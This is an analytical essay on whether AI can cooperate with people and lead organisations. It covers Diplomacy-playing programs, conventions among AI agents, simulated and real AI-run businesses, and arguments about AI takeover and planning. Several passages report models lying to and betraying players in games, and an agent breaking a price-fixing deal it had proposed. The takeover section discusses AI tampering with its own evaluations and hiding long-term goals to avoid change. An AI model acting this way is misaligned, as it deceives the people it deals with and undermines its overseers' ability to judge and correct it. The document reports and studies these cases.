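In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself and repeating what wins. This works very well in two-player zero-sum games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The copies learn to exploit any weakness in the program's play, and further training corrects it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that plays rock too often starts losing to paper. Over many rounds, the average share of each move approaches one third, and no opponent can beat that strategy on average.

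John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has such a strategy. In a balanced game, a player who uses it will at least break even on average however the opponent plays, so the player doesn't need to know anything about the opponent.

A program can therefore ignore human habits in these games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reproduces David Silver's account of how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go. During 40 days of self-play, it rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for its own. This did not hurt its play, and top human players now study the new openings.

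### Why the guarantee fails when players can cooperate

Suppose two allies can attack a rival from the north or the south and must choose without talking. The attack works only if both choose the same direction.

| | Partner goes north | Partner goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **Program goes north** | 3 points each | 0 points each |
| **Program goes south** | 0 points each | 2 points each |

Both ways of matching are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Either could become a convention, a way of coordinating that works because everyone expects the others to follow it, though other ways could work too.

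If the partner goes north with probability p, the program scores 3p points on average by going north and 2(1 − p) by going south. North is better whenever p is above 0.4. A program that starts by choosing at random and plays only with copies of itself will therefore learn to go north every time and score 3 points a game, the highest score possible.

Now suppose human players are used to going south and do so 90% of the time. With a human partner, the program averages 0.3 points (3 × 0.1), while a program that went south would average 1.8 (2 × 0.9). More self-play would not help, because the program already plays perfectly with copies of itself. It lacks the information that people usually go south, which nobody can work out from the rules.

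This problem comes from the need to cooperate, not the number of players. Self-play produced a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, possibly because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

### A program that learned without human data

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a system that learned Diplomacy entirely by playing against itself. It played a version without messages, in which players can communicate only through their moves. The game is hard to search because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn. DORA used one neural network to propose promising combinations and another to estimate how good the resulting positions were.

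In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players and won about 78% of the points, after a statistical adjustment for chance. But a second program, which the researchers trained only to exploit DORA's weaknesses, beat it in at least 86% of their games. DORA had these weaknesses because self-play only approximates the perfect strategy in a game this large.

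The full seven-player game went very differently. Players share the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres they hold, and seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. The researchers put one program at a table with six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, had learned from human games.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Average score of the single program |
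|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among players with human habits, and SearchBot did terribly among copies of DORA. The last two rows are the most informative, because the two versions of DORA differed only in the random numbers used in training. Each played well with its own copies and badly with the other's. They had probably settled on different conventions, as two programs might in the north–south game if they started with different tendencies.

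Many choices in Diplomacy require allies to coordinate. Two allies who attack together must agree on which unit moves and which supports it, and the support fails unless their orders match. Both arrangements may be equally good, in which case calculating their value doesn't help a player choose between them, and a player who chooses differently from the ally wastes the turn.

### Keeping the program close to human play

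Meta's next program, Diplodocus, combined self-play with human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate the moves in human games. They then used a method called piKL, in which each player maximises

expected score − λ × (distance from the human imitation).

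The number λ sets how strongly a player sticks to human habits. With this rule, the chance of choosing an order is proportional to

(how often humans choose it) × e^(expected score / λ).

Suppose humans choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B would raise the player's final score by two percentage points. With λ = 0.1, the rule chooses B about 12% of the time, which is close to human play. With λ = 0.01 it chooses B about 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.001 it nearly always chooses B.

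Diplodocus used a mixture of higher and lower values of λ to predict the other players' moves, but a very low value to choose most of its own. It therefore expected the others to play roughly as people do, with fewer blunders, and looked for the best response to that play.

The test consisted of 200 games, each with one program and six humans. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts and did not know which player was the program. Among the 43 players with at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

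Starting from human data was not enough. Another program began with networks trained on human games and then learned by ordinary self-play, and its moves became less human as training went on. Against a mixed group of other programs it scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Language models also learn first from human text and then by trial and error, so they might drift in a similar way, though the experiment did not test them.

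Some researchers have tried to build programs that cooperate with people without any human data. Bakhtin and colleagues note that this has had some success in simplified settings, but that nobody has shown it to be competitive with humans in large, complex ones. It may still be possible, for example if a program learns to avoid arbitrary conventions that a stranger could not guess. But some conventions are unavoidable, most clearly language, since a program that invented its own through self-play would almost certainly not invent English.

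### Cicero

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, played the full game with messages. According to Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, its training data came from 125,261 games on a Diplomacy website. About 40,000 of these included messages, nearly 13 million in total. During each turn, Cicero worked roughly as follows:

1. It predicted every player's orders from the board and from its own conversations with them. The predictions started from what humans usually do in such a position, and piKL shifted them toward moves that would benefit the player concerned. A promise therefore counted for less if breaking it would pay.
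2. It chose the orders that would do best against those predictions.
3. It formed an "intent" for each conversation, consisting of its own planned orders and the orders it wanted from the other player.
4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by today's standards, wrote a message to fit the intent.
5. Filters removed many messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or gave away too much to an enemy.
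6. It repeated the process whenever it sent or received a message, and finally submitted its latest orders.

Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. No message during the games suggested that any player thought Cicero was a machine.

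Cicero's messages were largely honest, because its language model had to describe the moves Cicero was planning when it wrote them. But Cicero could change its plan later in the turn. It also had no model of how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which probably helped hide its mistakes.

Later research suggests that Cicero's success had little to do with negotiation. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between Cicero and humans, and concluded that it won through strategy and was weak at persuasion and deception. It won 20 of the games, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), but Jonathan May, one of the researchers, described what it said during a game as "garbage". In some games the researchers let it send only basic strategic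 information, and in others no messages at all, but neither restriction changed its score significantly.

Cicero is therefore good evidence that a program can learn to choose moves that work well among people, but weak evidence that it can talk people into an agreement. Newer language models probably don't share Cicero's weakness in persuasion, since they did well against expert debaters.

### Language models as players and negotiators

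General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets any such model play the full game with messages, and reports that larger models did best but smaller ones played adequately. In Every's 2025 contest between leading models, the most successful ones lied to and betrayed the other players. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained further for the version without messages. The model scored 23.0% against a group of programs that included Cicero, all with their planning step switched off.

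Models have improved quickly at a related game, Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret "evil" team tries to deceive the other players. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) ran 386 games between teams of models. Its ratings imply that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, would win about 92% of games against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In one game, an evil player proposed that its leader accuse it of being evil. The other players executed the accused player, learned that the accusation was true, and trusted the leader until the evil team won.

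This is impressive teamwork, but each team consisted of copies of a single model. DORA also did very well when the other players were its own copies. Teammates built from the same model are likely to choose similar bluffs and respond to hints in similar ways, which makes coordination easier than with strangers.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for language models, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. Principles from research on human negotiation still mattered, including warmth, dominance and planning, as one would expect of systems that learned to negotiate from human text. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on a newer Yale analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models.

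The newest models did not play with skilled humans in any of these contests, so the results are poor evidence of how well AI would negotiate with people. They are more relevant to a future in which AI agents do much of people's bargaining for them. A person negotiating alone among such agents might be in the same position as SearchBot among copies of DORA, and have to learn the agents' conventions, as Go players have learned AlphaGo Zero's openings.

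### Conventions among AI agents

AI agents can also form conventions among themselves without anyone telling them what to agree on. Researchers usually test this with the "naming game", a repeated version of the north–south game. In each round, two agents each choose a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), for example, both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The agents remember their recent rounds but are not told to make the whole group agree.

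Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) that groups of 24 agents settled on a shared name. Groups could favour a particular name even when individual agents showed no preference for it.

Such preferences matter more as groups grow. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews a study that simulated very large groups, using choice probabilities measured from real models. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In large groups, the convention may therefore reflect only a slight bias in the model. Two large populations built from different models could each reach full agreement but settle on different words.

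De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, tested how large a group can get before it stops agreeing. Half of the agents started with one arbitrary opinion and half with another. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose its own. For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed the formula

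P = ½ × (tanh(β × m) + 1),

where m is the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. The "majority force" β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60% of the group holds the first opinion, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then chooses that opinion 60% of the time, and an agent with β = 3 chooses it 77% of the time.

A group of N agents can agree quickly only if β is above roughly ½ × ln N. Even in a nearly unanimous group, each agent has a chance of about e^(−2β) of choosing the minority opinion on its turn. If N times this chance is well above 1, at least one agent nearly always disagrees with the majority. A group of 50 therefore needs a β of about 2, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, which makes agreement even harder.

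The largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Meta's Llama 3 70B, 80 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The researchers compare these sizes with a limit of about 200 for informal human groups, and conclude that some models can coordinate in larger groups than people can without rules and institutions.

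That comparison is rather loose. The human figure comes from research on how many personal relationships someone can maintain, and no humans took part in the experiment. A thousand people who could all see a list of everyone's choices, and had no reason to prefer either option, might also agree quickly. The agents had nothing at stake, and those in each group all ran on the same model. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones might reach agreement in much larger groups.

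Still, the result matters if a superintelligence turns out to be an organisation of many copies. The copies may be able to agree on arbitrary choices without a leader, but this would not help them agree with people, who have their own conventions.

### Learning conventions from records

Meta's program DORA had an exact copy of the rules and a great deal of practice, but calculation was not enough because it had not learned what human players expected. This counts against the view that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out human cooperation from first principles. But two other Meta programs, Diplodocus and Cicero, used logs of moves and messages, which are quantifiable information, to learn what DORA had missed. Players had mostly picked up this practical knowledge by taking part, yet a program could learn enough of it from records to compete with good players.

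How far this extends beyond games depends partly on whether similar records exist. Cicero learned from more than 125,000 games with identical rules. There are far fewer records of ceasefire talks, and the conditions were different in each case. Language models have been trained on a lot of text about such talks, which may partly make up for this.

Diplomacy also leaves out much of what makes real agreements difficult. The game measures success in supply centres, but the parties to a peace agreement may disagree about what would count as success. Cicero's games were anonymous, so a player who betrayed an ally did not carry that reputation into the next game. The game has only seven players, and nobody else can join halfway through or change the rules. Each player also has complete control over their own forces, whereas a rebel leader who accepts a ceasefire still has to get thousands of fighters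 to stop shooting.

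## An AI chief executive against a human with AI advisers

Diplomacy players see the results of their orders at the end of every turn, but leading a company or a country means making plans whose results take years to appear. The long-chain argument depends on an AI being far better than people at making such plans. Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* makes the best-known case for doubting that any AI will be that much better.

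### Two companies

Barak and Edelman imagine a competition between two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. They think this is the right comparison because people who compete with an advanced AI will have AI tools of their own.

They divide goals by how soon someone can judge the result. Designing a bridge or writing a program is a short-term goal, because engineers can test the product on its own merits. Raising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

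An AI adviser recommends one decision at a time and explains how it would improve something measurable. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive instead follows a strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of thousands of possible continuations. The owners benefit only if they keep trusting it blindly.

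Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build an AI chief executive, but they doubt it would have much advantage over a human with AI advisers. They argue that AI could take control from people only if systems with long-term goals were far more useful than systems with only short-term goals. Otherwise, people could get nearly all of the benefit from the short-term systems.

The human chief executive has to judge the advisers' advice, yet by Barak and Edelman's definition nobody can judge a long-term strategy in advance. They partly answer this by arguing that checking an idea is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, although discovering it took several scientific revolutions. This answer holds for plans whose logic people can follow. If the best plan has no short explanation, the human must reject it or follow it blindly, and someone who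 always follows an AI's advice is no longer really running the company. Something similar happened in chess, where teams of a human and a program used to beat programs alone. Barak and Edelman note that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped, presumably because the human had nothing left to add.

### Why the advantage might shrink over time

Their main argument is that greater intelligence helps less over longer time horizons. As with the weather, a sophisticated forecaster can do much better than a simple one in the short term, but the advantage disappears beyond the point where useful prediction is possible.

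Suppose that each month a company's sales keep 90% of their previous distance from the long-run average, plus a random change. An analyst who knows this month's sales exactly can explain 81% of the variation in next month's sales (0.9²). An analyst with much poorer information explains half as much, about 40%. For sales a year ahead, the first analyst still explains twice as much as the second, but the figures are only 8% and 4%.

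AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence helps less in such systems, but argues that this does not show the benefit is close to zero. A more intelligent planner may still do better when detailed prediction is impossible, because it is difficult to work out good rules of thumb and when to use them. Also, many things that people predict badly are not inherently unpredictable.

A company's leader also makes many short-term decisions. If an AI chief executive were slightly better at hiring and pricing every week, the gains could accumulate over ten years without anyone having to predict ten years ahead.

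Barak and Edelman's second argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end, and each step has a chance p of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps is

(1 − p)^H.

If each step has a 5% chance of failure, about 60% of attempts get through ten steps, but only 0.6% get through a hundred. With a hundred steps, the system would learn from only about one attempt in 170. A real company also can't return to an earlier point and try a different decision, as a chess program can.

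### What the Swedish scores can show

Barak and Edelman cite average scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests for men who later entered various professions. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

| Occupation | Cognitive score, standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
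|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The figures only weakly support the claim. Chief executives of large companies score almost the same as lawyers and judges, so the contrast depends heavily on doctors, whom medical schools select largely by grades. Barak and Edelman count a decision as longer-term if it involves more people as well as more time, so on their theory intelligence should matter less at the top of a large company. But chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, which suggests the opposite.

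The test also could not have shown the result they were looking for. The army grades recruits from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so no group can average more than about two standard deviations above the mean.

AI Impacts suggests that companies may trade intelligence off against charisma, and others have made the same point about connections and luck. Suppose large companies choose their leaders from the top one in a thousand people on an overall score that includes intelligence. This group's average score is about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the score's correlation with intelligence is 0.25, the group will average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on intelligence (0.25 × 3.4), which matches the Swedish figure. In this model, more intelligence helps every candidate, however intelligent they already are. Leaders' average intelligence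 therefore cannot show whether the benefit runs out, and it is even weaker evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

### Losing control without a master plan

People who replied to the essay online objected that it covers only one route to losing control of AI. A system trained on short tasks might learn to tamper with the measurements people use to judge it. If people responded by judging it on results over longer periods, they would be training it to plan further ahead. An AI with a long-term goal of its own might also do well on every short task so that people keep using it unchanged. An AI with no special talent for long-term planning could rely on a short-term skill such as hacking. Barak and Edelman hope that people with AI tools could make computer systems secure enough to prevent this.

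These replies matter here because the human chief executive depends on the advisers. The politician in the earlier example loses because he trusts his AI, which slowly turns him against a loyal colleague, and nobody has to plan better than he does for this to happen.

### Rivals who make predictions too

Some sceptics give a different reason why machines that master board games may not master markets or politics. Go has fixed rules, whereas a market's behaviour depends on all the other traders and their programs. A program that learns from past prices must predict rival programs that learned from the same prices and may be trying to predict it.

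A classroom game shows the difficulty. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all pick 0. If the others average 30, the best choice is about 20. If they expect this and pick 20, the best choice is about 13. A brilliant player who picks 0 will lose to someone who knows how far ahead the others usually think, which changes as they learn.

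This is a good argument against the idea that a single AI could quietly outwit everyone, as long as its rivals have similar systems. The argument is much weaker if one system is far ahead. A planner can also do well without predicting every rival in detail, provided it predicts them better than they predict it.

### What has changed since 2022

The essay described reinforcement learning as having "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings. Developers now rely on it to train AI agents, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The formula for dead ends helps explain this. If the risk of a dead end at each step falls from 5% to 0.1%, about 90% of attempts get through a hundred steps and 37% get through a thousand. Agents can also notice and undo mistakes, so fewer mistakes are dead ends.

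This weakens the argument about training, but the distinction between short-term and long-term goals still partly holds. A finished program is a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense, however long it takes to write, because tests can check it within minutes and the agent can start again. Nobody can test a real company's ten-year strategy that quickly or run it again from the start.

Barak and Edelman also doubted that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, arguing that it is little help in persuading a dog to give up a bone. The contests in which AI changed more minds than champion debaters suggest they were wrong, at least about conversations in text.

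### Simulated companies

A simulation can cover years of business in a few hours, and researchers can repeat it. Several groups have used simulations to test AI agents as managers.

Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, put AI agents in charge of a lending company's finances for 11 simulated years. Each month, the agent chose whether to update the accounts, try to raise money, or wait. Two experienced finance professionals did the same task. Both kept the company alive to the end, and their scores, based on revenue and cash, averaged $152.2 million. The best AI model scored $78.8 million, and five of the eleven models never kept the company alive to the end.

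The two professionals spent 94% of their months updating the accounts, and they raised a lot of money before the downturn. Most of the AI failures came during the downturn, between about months 40 and 60. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 waited in 99% of months until the cash ran out. This is fairly good evidence that those models planned badly, but two people are a small sample, and much stronger models have come out since the test appeared in March.

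*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models $1 million each to run a software start-up for 500 simulated days. The models set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers, but could not directly observe anyone's satisfaction. Only three models finished any run with more than $1 million. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching $12.6 million in one run, although another of its three runs ended in bankruptcy. A fixed rule that kept prices constant and concentrated on a few customer groups made $15.8 million.

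The rule had an advantage because the researchers tried many versions of it in the simulator and reported the best one, while the agents had only three runs each. But Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could have made up to about $2.2 billion, and neither the models nor the rule came close to that. When they shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still lost money. This suggests that the models had problems besides the length of the plan, though a new company may need more than 50 days to earn back what it spends on finding customers.

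In both of these tests, the agent was the only AI manager. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight AI-run companies competed for the same customers for 500 simulated days. The researchers ran the simulation 27 times, sometimes replacing one of the agents with a fixed rule.

| Test | Best AI model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 11 years | $78.8 million | Two professionals: $152.2 million |
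| Chen and colleagues, 500 days | $12.6 million in the best of three runs | Fixed rule: $15.8 million |
| Yan and colleagues, 500 days | Average gain of $117,000 | Fixed rule: average loss of $47,000 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first in this market, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with an average gain of $98,000. Five of the eight models did worse than the rule. Sol had lost to the fixed rule in the start-up simulation, so a model's result against a rule depends a good deal on the simulator and on how the researchers chose the rule.

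The companies also affected one another. When Sol replaced the rule at a company, that company did about $132,000 better on average, but the market did $90,000 worse. When Astra replaced it, the company did $116,000 better and the market did $467,000 better, apparently because the company's rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in sales. A planner that studied only its own company would have missed most of these effects.

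AI agents sometimes try to influence their rivals through agreements. In a simulation where AI models ran competing vending machines for a year, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money.

### Real shops and cafés

Andon Labs, the company behind the vending simulation, also lets AI agents run real businesses. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco with an agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the products, set the prices and hired the staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively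 the shop's chief executive.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written. In September the shop was still losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

A café in Stockholm has done no better under Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, permits and suppliers competently. But *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within a month it had spent over $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of food and drink. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, probably because it could no longer see its earlier orders. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*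 (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

The newest models have been tested only very briefly. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money. Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, but sold nothing. Few human founders would make a profit in three days either, and ranking models by profit over so short a time rewards them for doing almost nothing.

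None of these businesses had a comparable human-run business with the same budget and location, and many new cafés and shops lose money, so we can't tell how much worse the AI was than an ordinary manager. The agents could do most of the separate tasks, but they lost track of past decisions and failed to find enough customers.

Real customers can also work against a manager. Andon Labs handled the technology for an earlier AI-run vending machine, which went bankrupt after reporters talked the AI into giving away all its stock.

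### Predicting which ventures will succeed

AI has done much better at judging other people's businesses. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had language models and people predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The projects were still collecting money, so no one could look up the answer. Each model read anonymous 500-word summaries and compared every project with every other. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects.

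| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five projects' money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |

The last column, which matters most to an investor, compares the money raised by a forecaster's top five picks with the money raised by the five most successful projects. The managers ranked the weaker projects inaccurately but identified the most successful ones about as well as the leading models did.

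The gap between the best model and the best investor could still be due to chance (p = 0.063). There were also about 20 models and only three investors, so the top score among the models was more likely to be inflated by luck. In a second round with 26 new projects and no human participants, the leading models did well again, though they were less accurate than in the first.

The people in the tournament could not use AI. When Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the correlation was 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. A human chief executive with an AI adviser would therefore have done better here by accepting its ranking unchanged. This counts against the idea that human judgment always adds something, but it fits Barak and Edelman's view that AI will be most useful for work whose results people can soon check. The fundraising ended within weeks, and the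 forecaster did not have to run any of the projects. Csaszar told Michigan's business school that the team does not claim strategy has had its "chess moment" (Smelser, 2026, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*).

*Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, in Communications of the ACM, argues against extending such results to strategy because AI learns from past data, while the most important decisions often go against the data. In the 2000s, investors and hotel experts saw no evidence that people would stay in strangers' homes. Airbnb's founders believed people would if someone solved the problem of trust, so they built a website with ratings and produced that evidence.

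The article's examples of AI failing simple puzzles are out of date, and the Kickstarter results show that models can judge some products they have never seen. Many founders who ignore the evidence also fail, but few people write about them. The article's point about experiments is good, though, because some of the information a leader needs does not exist until somebody acts, so reasoning about existing records cannot supply it. An AI could run such experiments too, but it would also have to wait for the results.

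### How high managerial talent goes

Some people think political and managerial talent has a low ceiling, for machines as well as humans. Chess has clear rules and little luck, so the best players win consistently. Few politicians or executives succeed repeatedly in different settings, which suggests that those who succeed once were mostly the right person at the right time. Barak and Edelman mention Steve Jobs, who succeeded at Apple but not at NeXT.

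Repeated success would be rare even if talent mattered a great deal. If an ordinary leader has a 20% chance of success with each company and a gifted one has 40%, only about 6% of gifted leaders will succeed with three companies in a row (0.4³). A career is too short to reveal much about a leader's talent, and it also leaves little time to learn. Copies of an AI could manage thousands of small companies at once and share what they learned, so the human record does not establish a limit on how well an AI could perform.

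These tests also left out much of the work of leading a large organisation. A chief executive has to win over a board, settle disputes between departments and keep the loyalty of people who could leave. The simulated companies had no employees who might resist a decision, and Luna and Mona managed only a few people.

Nobody has yet run the competition that Barak and Edelman imagined, and a clear result would take a long time. Suppose AI leadership raised a company's growth by two percentage points a year. After ten years the company would be about 22% larger than its rival, which shareholders would value, but the rival could still compete. If growth typically varies by 30 points across companies and years, researchers would need about 3,500 company-years under each kind of leadership to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 350 companies under AI and 350 under humans with AI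 advisers, that would take ten years, and the AI models would be out of date long before then.

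## The Habermas Machine: can agreement be computed?

Nobody can order two hostile parties to agree the way a chief executive can tell employees what to do. Some of the best arguments that an outsider can't work out an agreement for them date from long before language models. Google DeepMind has since built the Habermas Machine, which partly tests those arguments. It drafts statements for groups of people who disagree, using what they write about their own views.

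### Knowledge that stays with its holders

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning of the economy. If one mind had all the relevant facts and knew what everyone wanted, he wrote, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But no mind ever has all those facts. Each person knows only a few, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty.

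Hayek thought a planner could not simply collect this knowledge. Statisticians have to combine things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision. Other people can use such knowledge only if they leave the decision to the person who has it or get that person's active cooperation. Prices partly solve the problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most never learn about the closure.

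Hayek conceded that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same result. His objection was therefore about getting the information, which faster calculation does not provide.

AI does weaken his point about statistics, because a language model can read a shipping agent's emails about a particular ship and its cargo instead of relying on an average. It weakens his point about cooperation less, because people form some of this knowledge only when they have to make a decision. A farmer may not know how little water she could manage with until a neighbour offers to buy some.

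People also have reasons to mislead a planner. Suppose five farmers share 100 units of water and each needs 20. The planner asks how much they need and divides the water in proportion to their answers. If one farmer says 40 and the others say 20, that farmer gets about 33 units and the others get about 17 each. An AI could check the claim against satellite images of the crops, but it would be much harder to check a claim about how much a family minds giving up its farm.

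### Problems without an agreed definition

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) divided problems into "tame" and "wicked" ones. A chess puzzle is tame because everyone can tell whether someone has solved it. Street crime, poverty and the route of a motorway are wicked, meaning tricky rather than evil.

"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" lists ten properties of wicked problems. Several of them give planners little chance to practice: nobody can test a solution immediately, every attempt has lasting consequences, and no two cases are quite alike. But the first property matters most for an AI. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because people who define it differently are already proposing different solutions. Someone who says that poverty comes from a lack of skills is proposing better schools, and someone who blames poor health is proposing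 better clinics.

A computer can search for the best plan only after somebody has decided how to measure success. Suppose one policing plan would cut a city's crimes from 1,000 to 800, mostly in its safest district. Another would cut them only to 850, but mostly in its most dangerous district. The first plan would prevent more crimes overall, but the second would do more for the people who suffer most. As with closing schools during the pandemic, more data would not settle the choice. Rittel and Webber thought choosing the measure was the wicked part of the problem, and probably more essential than the search that follows.

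*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) applies this argument to three tasks for AI. Hardly anyone objects to using AI to predict when a machine will break down. Most people want pupils to learn more, but they disagree about how much data a school should collect to achieve it. For "better political decisions", they disagree even about the goal. People have to negotiate an objective before the AI can start, so Rehak calls it circular to expect AI to produce an apolitical solution. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) likewise note in their introduction to a handbook, *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, that there is no established science of what a society should optimise.

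This argument is strong against an AI that announces the best policy for a country, but much weaker against one that helps people negotiate. Rittel and Webber wanted planning to become a process of argument in which the participants gradually form a picture of both the problem and the solution, and nothing in their account requires a human to run that process.

### When people reject a correct answer

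The argument from legitimacy applies even if the AI knows everything it needs to know. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual practice of training AI against a world that does not respond to it. They doubt that a more capable system could predict the world's responses, partly because the release of a powerful AI creates situations that no past data describe, and partly because people react to being predicted.

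But they argue that even a perfect forecaster could not replace participation. Open procedures let people add what they know, demand reasons and challenge the outcome. If an AI skips those procedures, people may resist or ignore even a technically correct decision.

The loss from this can be large. Suppose five villages share a river, and a plan for dividing the water works only if all five keep to it. An AI's plan is worth 100 if it works, but nobody consulted the villages, so each has only a 70% chance of keeping to it. A plan that the villages argued out themselves is worth 80 if it works, and each has a 90% chance of keeping to it. If the villages decide independently, the AI's plan works 17% of the time (0.7⁵) and is worth 17 on average, while the villages' plan works 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and is worth 47 on average.

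A clever planner could include this in its calculation and choose the plan with the higher average. But if people object to not being consulted, that plan will involve consulting them, so the planner will still need their participation.

The argument has limits. Trivedi and colleagues are writing about open societies, and a dictator can often coordinate people by force. People also follow many rules they had no part in making, such as which side of the road to drive on, because everyone gains from following the same rule. Legitimacy matters most when some people have to give something up.

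### How the machine drafts a statement

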